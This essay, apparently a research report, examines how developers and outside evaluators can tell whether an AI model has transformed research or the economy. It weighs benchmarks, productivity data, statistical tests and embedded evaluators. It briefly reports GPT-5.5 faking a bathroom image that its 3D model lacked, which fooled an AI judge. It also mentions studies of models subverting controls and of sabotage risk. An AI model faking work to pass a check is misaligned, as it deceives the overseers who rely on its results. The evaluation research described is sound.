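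The effect of hiring is harder to estimate because it depends on how research output grows with the number of researchers. The company has 40% more researchers, and its research methods used to produce 6 points a year. If output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, the new staff account for 1.1 points, and 5.4 of the extra 10 can be attributed to AI. If output rises in direct proportion, the new staff account for 2.4 points, and AI's share falls to 4.1. A system would therefore meet a rule requiring AI to cause half of the acceleration under the first assumption but not the second.

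What remains may also come from something other than AI, such as a lucky discovery or better management. Subtraction can also hide AI's contribution. If Claude filtered the new data, or Codex rewrote the training software so that the same chips did more work, the gain is counted under data or computing. Staff therefore need to ask what produced each improvement as well as which category it belongs to.

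The effects of different causes can also multiply. Suppose more computing alone would have made research 1.25 times as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.6 times as fast, and together they double its speed. AI's share of the increase is 60% if the company measures what AI would have added alone, and 75% if it measures what would be lost without AI. Both figures are correct, so the company should say which one its threshold uses.

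The timing of an acceleration is a further check on its cause. If it began before staff used agents heavily, it must have had another cause, at least at first. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its human researchers worked, so they are a poor explanation for any acceleration in 2025. An acceleration that began after staff started using agents heavily isn't proof that the agents caused it, because companies often buy more computing and adopt better AI in the same months. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company pointed out that its available computing had also grown a great deal.

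Taking the new model away is less informative if other things change too, as they may. After OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026, the computing assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models, so the total hardly changed. Researchers who lose access to a model will similarly switch to the next best one or move to different work. Withdrawing a model therefore measures its advantage over the alternatives, and the company should track what researchers do instead.

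METR combined several of these methods at Anthropic, examining compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and interviews. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but this estimate is very uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

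These findings conflict less than they seem to, because computing power for training is only one input, and a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. METR's estimate deserves weight because METR saw internal records that most outsiders can't examine, but it had no comparison group of similar researchers working without the new models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic could narrow the range by giving its next model to half of its teams, chosen at random, a month before the others. The waiting teams would lose some speed, which is probably why companies rarely do this.

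## Measuring effects on other work and on science

A developer can decide which of its own teams get a new model first, but it has much less control over the rest of the economy. Evidence from outside its laboratory comes more slowly, and more things can explain it. The delays below are rough guides:

| Measure | Delay after the model is ready | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on paid work | Weeks | A better harness, a bigger budget, a lenient judge |
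| Customers' behaviour | Weeks to months | Price cuts, marketing, novelty |
| Output of firms | Months to over a year | Other models, new ways of working, pressure to meet a target |
| Employment | A year or more | Interest rates, trade, too much hiring earlier |
| National productivity | Several years | Almost anything else in the economy |

### Tests built from real jobs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of office work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US output. OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total earnings that consist mainly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

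For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the models and a professional. They could sometimes guess the source because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI created the test, so it is mildly reassuring that a rival's model came first.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, winning 60% of comparisons with professionals and tying 14%. Because ties count as successes, two equally skilled professionals would each score above 50%. If they tied 14% of the time, each would win half of the remaining 86% and score 57%.

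Many later results come from a version run by Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports an Elo rating of 1,861 for Opus 5, over 100 points above Fable 5, so the judge should prefer Opus 5's work to Fable 5's at least 64% of the time. The rating doesn't measure how either model compares with a professional. Quality rankings also may not reflect a drop in the effort each task takes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, while Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 took 60.

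The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on whole freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork who had already done the work for clients. The 240 projects they kept had taken people 28.9 hours on average. Three human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

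The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives more recent scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Fable 5 also ranks first on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. It completed about 38 of the 240 projects. If those projects are a fair sample of similar work, its true completion rate is probably between 12% and 21%.

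Part of the sixfold rise came from better elicitation. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. Fable 5, which costs more per token, had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others. Running one of the 2025 models with the new setup would show how much of the rise came from better models.

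Human graders are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, which had completed 3.3% of projects. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the score from human graders. The judge was supposed to open the files and examine them as a client would, but it could not reliably operate the professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. A developer that relied on this judge would have seen a much larger improvement than human graders found.

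The RLI also gives a reason not to apply time horizons to work in general. Models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. They could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is another test of professional work for autumn 2026 models, with 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest at 45.9%, and Astra scores 42.6%. The difference is four tasks, too few to show a large advance of one model over the other.

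### Why separate tasks don't add up to a job

A model could match experts on every GDPval task and still be unable to replace them. Each task comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model submits its work only once. The test leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. The RLI's projects are closer to complete jobs, but they also exclude teamwork and contact with clients.

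Suppose an accountant spends half of a 40-hour week on tasks like those in GDPval, and an AI does 74% of those tasks well enough. The other half goes to finding out what clients want and chasing missing documents. The accountant now needs four hours to check the AI's work, 5.2 hours to redo the failures and 20 hours for everything else, or 29.2 hours in total. The AI has saved 27% of the accountant's time, which is a large gain, but the firm still needs an accountant.

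Brand and Burnham expect high scores to lead people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. A developer could test a whole job by giving the model a role for a month, with an inbox, a manager and colleagues who sometimes forget to pass on information. The most useful measurement would be how many hours people spent helping it.

### Asking an AI to make money

Some people prefer a single decisive test. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, with very little human help. *A Simple Evaluation for Transformative AI* (2025) proposes a simpler version, in which the AI gets internet access and the address of a bitcoin account, and has 24 hours to increase the balance by any means.

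An honest pass of Suleyman's test would be impressive. The AI would have to find something to sell, deal with suppliers and customers, and recover from its mistakes, all without anyone preparing the task for it. But a bank balance doesn't show how the money got there:

- **Luck.** An AI that gambles at fair odds until it has either $1 million or nothing will succeed 10% of the time. If ten teams try this independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass.
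- **Fraud and debt.** The bitcoin test accepts a phishing scam or a loan. A successful scam would be good evidence of danger, but it creates nothing of value, and a loan leaves a debt that the balance doesn't show.
- **A narrow trick.** The AI might find one pricing error on one website. The trick would stop working once the owner noticed, and it would say little about the AI's ability to do other work.

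*A Simple Evaluation for Transformative AI* expects the test to be too difficult to give useful warning, because an AI that could pass would probably already be disruptive. That is plausible for Suleyman's version, but the bitcoin version sets no minimum amount, so an AI could pass by persuading a stranger to send it a few cents.

A developer could learn more by running the test 20 times in different markets and allowing only legal methods. An accountant would work out the total profit after debts, computing costs and failed runs, and compare it with what people made from the same starting sum. Even then, the AI might fail only because banks refused to open an account for it.

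### What customers do

Once a model is on sale, its developer can see whether customers give it longer jobs, how often they correct its work and whether they keep paying after the first few weeks. To separate the model's effect from novelty and price cuts, the developer could give a random group of customers early access and compare them with those still waiting.

Data from freelance platforms can also show which services customers stop buying from people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's UCLA study of almost 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to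 AI. Price became more predictive of who got hired, while freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less predictive.

These are real changes in what people buy, but Siddiq and Zhang compare the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Their 7% covers more than three years of successive models, so it can't be used to measure the effect of any one model.

### More activity, fewer results

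Firms can count their output more easily than they can judge its value. In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests (code changes that colleagues have approved). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

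Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' more cautious estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold rise, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same months. The gain grew gradually as people used the AI tools more. The increase does not seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request got larger.

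The extra code had to be reviewed, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but nobody measured the value of the added code.

He and colleagues could not separate the effects of the three new Claude models released during the study. As a check, they added an imaginary release in August 2025, when no model launched, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. So a rise in output after a release is weak evidence of that release's effect, even with detailed records from a single company.

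Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the path from code to finished products. They matched over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of AI coding tools, up to agents that work unattended:

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
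|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps has grown in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

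Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on code and human effort, chosen here for illustration, this gives

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. That limit would rise if models did more of the reviewing and launching. A developer looking for a transformative system should therefore watch whether releases, and people's use of them, start to catch up with the amount of code.

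The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and it can measure quality only indirectly. It also covers the field where AI tools are most advanced, so the pattern could differ in other industries.

### Checking a claimed discovery

Science can provide evidence sooner than economic statistics, but the first account of a discovery often comes from the company that made the model. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

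On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to TNW, many came with computer-checked proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

**Was the result new?** A search of published papers can miss unpublished work, so the developer should also ask specialists in the subject. In mathematics, a theorem may look new but follow easily from an older result in different notation. The Copenhagen group says it already knew about the enzyme system, though the system may well have been new to the literature.

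People may have contributed to the result by choosing the question, providing data or steering the model away from mistakes. In the enzyme case, the most useful evidence would be a complete record of what Claude proposed before and after it received the group's findings. Anthropic could also give 20 fresh copies of the same model everything except those findings. If 15 of them proposed the same system, the findings weren't essential, but if none did, Claude probably depended on them.

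**How many attempts failed?** Calculating a success rate requires the number of problems the model tried, as well as the number of manuscripts it produced. A model that produced 722 good results from 1,000 problems would have succeeded 72% of the time, and mathematicians could bring it their own problems with some confidence. If it had tried 50,000, its success rate would be 1.4%, and it might have solved only the easy ones. The developer should publish the full list of problems and the cost of the attempts, and say which results had special treatment. TNW reported that a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure.

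**Who verified it?** A proof that passes Lean is very unlikely to contain a logical error, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Experts have to read other proofs themselves. Suppose 300 manuscripts have no formal proof, and experts find no serious errors in a random sample of 30. Up to about 10% of the 300 could still have serious errors. Reading them all would take 6,000 hours at 20 hours each, so mathematicians would face the same problem as the software company's reviewers. To verify an enzyme, another laboratory has to make it and test what it does.

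In early October 2026, the theorems with Lean proofs were fairly well established. The other manuscripts still needed checking, and Claude's share of the credit for the enzyme system was in dispute.

An ordinary advance may produce a genuine discovery if it has a large computing budget. If the developer's previous model makes most of the same discoveries with the same information and budget, the new model's improvements explain little of the result.

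### What growth and employment can correct later

Employment figures are slow and hard to interpret. If AI makes programmers more productive, companies may hire fewer of them, or more because cheaper software creates new demand. Comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI helps remove the effect of a general downturn, but it doesn't separate the effect of one model from that of another.

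Effects on national productivity take even longer to appear, because technologies take years to spread. Suppose a model cuts costs by 30% on tasks that make up 10% of the economy, and a fifth of firms use it in the first year. The saving across the economy is 0.6% (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2). Annual productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons, and statistical offices keep revising their figures. By the time a clear rise appeared, firms would have replaced the model several times.

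Productivity may dip at first, while firms spend money on retraining and reorganising. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, so dismissing computers on the basis of the 1987 figures would have been premature.

Early figures should therefore change a verdict only a little. Suppose a developer gives a model generation a 20% chance of being transformative, and three years later productivity has not visibly risen. If that would happen 60% of the time with a transformative generation and 95% of the time with an ordinary one, the probability falls only to 14%. After fifteen years, a transformative generation might leave no visible rise only 5% of the time, so if productivity still had not visibly risen by then, the probability would fall to about 1%.

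To make such corrections possible, the developer has to record its predictions at release, including which industries should change first and by how much. If growth in those industries later rises sharply, the developer can check which early measures had changed and give them more weight when it judges the next model.

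## Combining the evidence and deciding who judges

Productivity figures come years too late to guide a decision about one model. In the weeks after training, a developer has only a few imperfect signals, such as a score above the trend or a trial in which some teams got more done. It has to turn these into a probability that the model is transformative, and someone has to decide how to respond.

### What a positive result is worth

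Suppose 5% of new models are transformative, and a test flags 80% of those but also 10% of ordinary models. Out of 1,000 new models, the test flags 40 of the 50 transformative ones and 95 of the 950 ordinary ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, are transformative. The test classifies most models correctly, but ordinary models are so common that it flags more of them than transformative ones.

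This calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 1 to 19. A positive result multiplies them by 8 (80% divided by 10%), and a negative one multiplies them by 0.22 (20% divided by 90%). A second positive result from an independent test multiplies them by 8 again, which gives 64 to 19, or a probability of 77%.

| Share of new models that are transformative | One positive | Two independent positives | One positive and one independent negative |
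|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 39% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 31% |

Nobody knows what share of leading models are transformative, and this starting share affects the conclusion as much as the test results do. Only one of 23 leading models on Epoch AI's index made a clear jump, which suggests a share of about 4%, but that jump was far smaller than an industrial revolution. A company should therefore repeat the calculation with several starting shares and publish all the results.

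The test's error rates are also uncertain. Staff can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the test on older models that turned out to be ordinary. They can't measure how often it catches transformative models, because they have none to try it on. The best substitute is probably a past jump in capability, such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. If a test would have missed that jump, there is little reason to assume that it catches 80% of transformative models.

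### Two tests that make the same mistake

The probability rises from 30% to 77% only if the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose instead that both tests use the same harness, and that the second test repeats 60% of the first's false flags and 90% of its correct ones. Of the 135 models that the first test flagged, the second then flags 36 transformative ones and 57 ordinary ones, so the probability that a model flagged by both is transformative is only 39%.

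Two good tests should agree about a strong model, but tests can also agree because they are wrong about the same models. This can happen when they share tasks, an AI judge, or answers that the model saw in training. Anthropic's and the outsiders' scores for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, came from the same data, so they count as one finding.

In principle, a company can measure how much two tests' false alarms overlap. Suppose it ran both tests on the same 100 ordinary models and each raised ten false alarms. Independent tests would both be wrong about one model on average, while the pair in the example would both be wrong about six. Few companies have 100 suitable models. An easier check is to ask what single fault could have produced both results. If staff can name one, such as a leaked set of answers, they should either fix it and rerun the tests or count the two results as one.

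The second signal should differ from the first as much as possible. After a surprising benchmark score, another benchmark adds less evidence than a trial with matched teams or a test that outsiders wrote and kept secret.

### When to act

The first section gave a rule for taking precautions: act when the probability exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. Each precaution has its own *F*, and its own *M*, which should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. So a company needs several levels. Here are some illustrative ones:

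| Precaution | Loss from a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Two more weeks of testing | 99 times as large | 1% |
| Restricting use inside the company | 9 times as large | 10% |
| Delaying release for months | 1.5 times as large | 40% |

With a 5% starting share, one positive result justifies the first two precautions but not the third. Two independent positives justify all three.

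Given these levels, "cannot rule it out" means exactly that the probability that the model is transformative is still above the level for some precaution. Starting from 5%, a single negative result leaves a probability of 1.2%, which is still enough to justify more testing. If the test catches only 40% of transformative models because of poor elicitation, a negative result leaves 3.4%. A developer often can't say whether its model is transformative, but it can say which precautions the remaining doubt justifies.

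OpenAI gave this kind of answer about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" level, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began a limited release, with only a small group given access to the full cyber abilities.

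If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, staff would have worked with a critical model for 25 more days under the old controls. If later tests had cleared Astra, the restrictions during those 25 days would have been unnecessary, but they would have done fairly little harm, because most of the computing taken from Astra-class models went to other models. The decision looks right in either case. OpenAI made both judgements itself, but its verdict is easier to believe than an all-clear would have been, because it restricted OpenAI's own product. We can't tell from one confirmed warning how often such warnings will prove correct.

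Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports an earlier case. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections after its evaluators found that the model *might* be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection. But it had not published the detailed warning signs for that level, which it had promised in 2023 to define in advance, so outsiders had little way to check that claim.

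"Cannot rule it out" will become meaningless if a company says it about every model and never returns to the question. OpenAI's statement was useful because it came with restrictions and was followed by a verdict. A developer should say which result would let it lift the precautions and when it expects that result.

### When to test

A review just before public release comes too late, because the company's own researchers may have already used the model for months. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk. It asked companies to disclose how they decide to scale up their models and how they limit the risks of using them internally, and it called for much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

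The case for this has since grown stronger. The Indian Express reports that the internal models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in November. Anyone who examined only public models would have missed them. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the company uses it for four months before release. By then the company has done research that would have taken six months at the old pace, and the next model may already be in training.

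| When | What the developer does | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Writes down forecasts, a starting probability and the level for each precaution | The size of the run and the security around it |
| At checkpoints | Runs cheap tests and compares them with the forecasts | Whether to pause training |
| Before internal use | Tests with full elicitation, and has someone outside the team review the results | Which staff get the model, and how closely the company monitors it |
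| After one to three months of internal use | Measures the effect on its own research | Plans for the next model |
| Before release | Tests the exact version that customers will get | Public access and safeguards |
| When the setup changes | Reruns a small set of hard tasks | Whether the earlier verdict still applies |

A busy company will most want to skip the review before internal use, since staff need to use a model to learn what it can do. A small group can start using the model under close monitoring while the tests continue.

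The last row is easy to forget because the model itself hasn't changed. But memory lets a model carry what it learned in one job into the next, and a new harness or more copies can also extend what it can do. Because a full review after every software update would be impractical, the developer could keep 30 tasks that the model narrowly failed and rerun them after each substantial change, or whenever the number of copies working together grows tenfold. If the old setup solves two of them on the rerun and the new setup solves ten, the earlier verdict no longer holds and the full review should start again.

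Some changes happen gradually, so regular reviews are useful too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* recommends that outsiders periodically assess the risks from AI use inside every leading developer.

### Judges inside the company

The team that built a model knows best which results were flukes, what the harness couldn't do and which tricks nobody has tried yet. But it has also spent months trying to make the model succeed, and may have promised a launch date. The team should supply and explain the evidence, but someone else should decide whether the model is transformative.

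A separate internal group can see nearly as much and can restrict a model the same day. Anthropic tried publishing an internal review in October 2025, alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In that report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Two Anthropic researchers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the internal review, and METR wrote an external one that was released with it. This format is good because readers can see whether the insiders and the outsiders raise the same objections. But internal reviewers still work for the same company as the people they review, and usually have a financial stake in its success.

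Outsiders who work from a finished report are more independent but slower. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the period up to 15 July. METR published its review of the section on automated research 113 days later, on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had finished training two newer models. METR's review still helps people decide how far to trust the company, but it came too late to guide decisions about the models the report covered.

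### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Embedded evaluators are meant to combine an outsider's independence with an insider's access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. When Anthropic wrote this in September 2026, there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

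NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that on 14 October METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also wrote that outsiders running their own experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

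The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. NDTV reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

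Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic does withhold the architecture, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is probably that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners.

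Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Those in its lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report on these terms. However good its review is, readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved a damning one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors whose access is narrower:

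- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run, and also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors.
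- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but argued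 that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work.

Apollo's publication terms are a compromise. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This right is important because it lets readers take the refusal into account, which they couldn't do if the report left the information out without saying so.

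All four assessments in OpenAI's programme concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. A bigger gap for this judgement is that none of the assessors has the job of deciding whether a model has sped up OpenAI's research or reached a new level of ability. To decide that, they would need to see scores for unreleased models, records of experiments and computing, and the forecasts staff made before training. METR saw much of this at Anthropic in a separate 11-week study, although Anthropic redacted a good deal of the published version.

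Access is also of limited use without time. The outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had only six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. If evaluators use the developer's own model for such work, they will miss the same problems the model does.

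METR's independence looks fairly good by the standards of the field. METR relies on donations and accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies. According to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and tokens. But it needs the companies' permission to evaluate their systems again, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh verdict may find the next agreement harder to get, even if nobody says so. Longer contracts that a company can't cancel over a finding would help, as would having someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

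### Governments and contractual panels

A government institute doesn't depend on a company for its budget, and it may have classified knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in August 2024 the institute signed agreements to receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. These agreements were voluntary, and access to a model lets an institute test what the model can do but not how much it has changed the developer's research. Institutes also answer to governments, whose interest in safety can change after an election.

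Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, the companies did not name the experts or say what test they would use. They have renegotiated their partnership several times, so the clause may no longer apply in this form.

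A panel like this can protect a business partner from a false alarm, but it can't prevent a transformative system from being missed, because it acts only after OpenAI declares AGI. A company that doesn't recognise what it has built, or prefers not to say, won't make that declaration. A test for AGI could also miss a narrower system that is already transforming research. A safety panel would need the power to start a review itself and to see the evidence before the company reaches a conclusion.

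### More than one judge

No single judge has full access, real independence and the freedom to publish, so a developer should use several and agree beforehand what happens when they disagree. Suppose, as before, that 5% of models are transformative. An internal group, an embedded evaluator and a government institute each flag 80% of transformative models and 10% of ordinary ones, and their errors are independent.

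The first judge to finish flags the model, which puts the probability that it is transformative at 30%. The company should restrict internal use without waiting for the other two judges. If both later clear the model, the probability falls to 2%, so the company can lift the restriction and continue testing. If only one of them also flags it, the probability is 43%, just enough to delay release under the levels above. A company that waited for all three judges to flag a model before acting would catch only 51% of transformative models.

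Judges who read the same company documents will make some of the same mistakes, so two clearances will be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. At least one judge should choose its own tasks, run them with its own harness, and write down its verdict before hearing what the others think.

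## A worked case: Anthropic's models in 2026

Throughout 2026, Anthropic and METR repeatedly considered whether AI had sped up the company's progress enough to cross its own acceleration threshold. Crossing it requires Anthropic's models to improve at twice the earlier pace, with automated research plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase. In August, Anthropic said publicly that it had not yet crossed the threshold. In November, after eleven weeks with the company's records, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled. Their estimates differed less than their conclusions did, and much of the dispute is about baselines and wording.

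### A staff survey in February

Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in AI or another field. Much of the evidence was private. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it included internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

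METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its sample size, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The survey relied on estimates that people find hard to make. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial, for example, believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

One miscounted answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 16 researchers whether its model could replace a junior colleague. If all 16 say no, up to about 17% of the research staff could still think the answer is yes (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/16)). If one of the 16 left the question blank, the company can't say that all 16 said no. A single yes would be worth following up, because that person may have found a way of using the model that nobody else has tried.

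METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway. It relied on evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So the conclusion was probably right, but a survey like this would have been a poor way to notice when it stopped being true.

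### One strong model in the spring

When Claude Mythos Preview arrived in the spring, the debate shifted from staff opinions to scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model's score seemed to reflect about six months of progress in two months.

This was three times the normal pace, but it lasted only two months, so one model was not enough to tell whether the pace had doubled for good. A lasting doubling would have given Anthropic 24 months of progress over a full year. If later models had returned to the old pace, the total would have been 16 months, an acceleration factor of 1.33.

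Todd also looked at revenue, which doesn't depend on benchmarks. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total could speed up just because Anthropic's share of it was rising.

Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Conversely, one company's growth can accelerate while the industry's total hardly changes.

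### What Anthropic wrote in August

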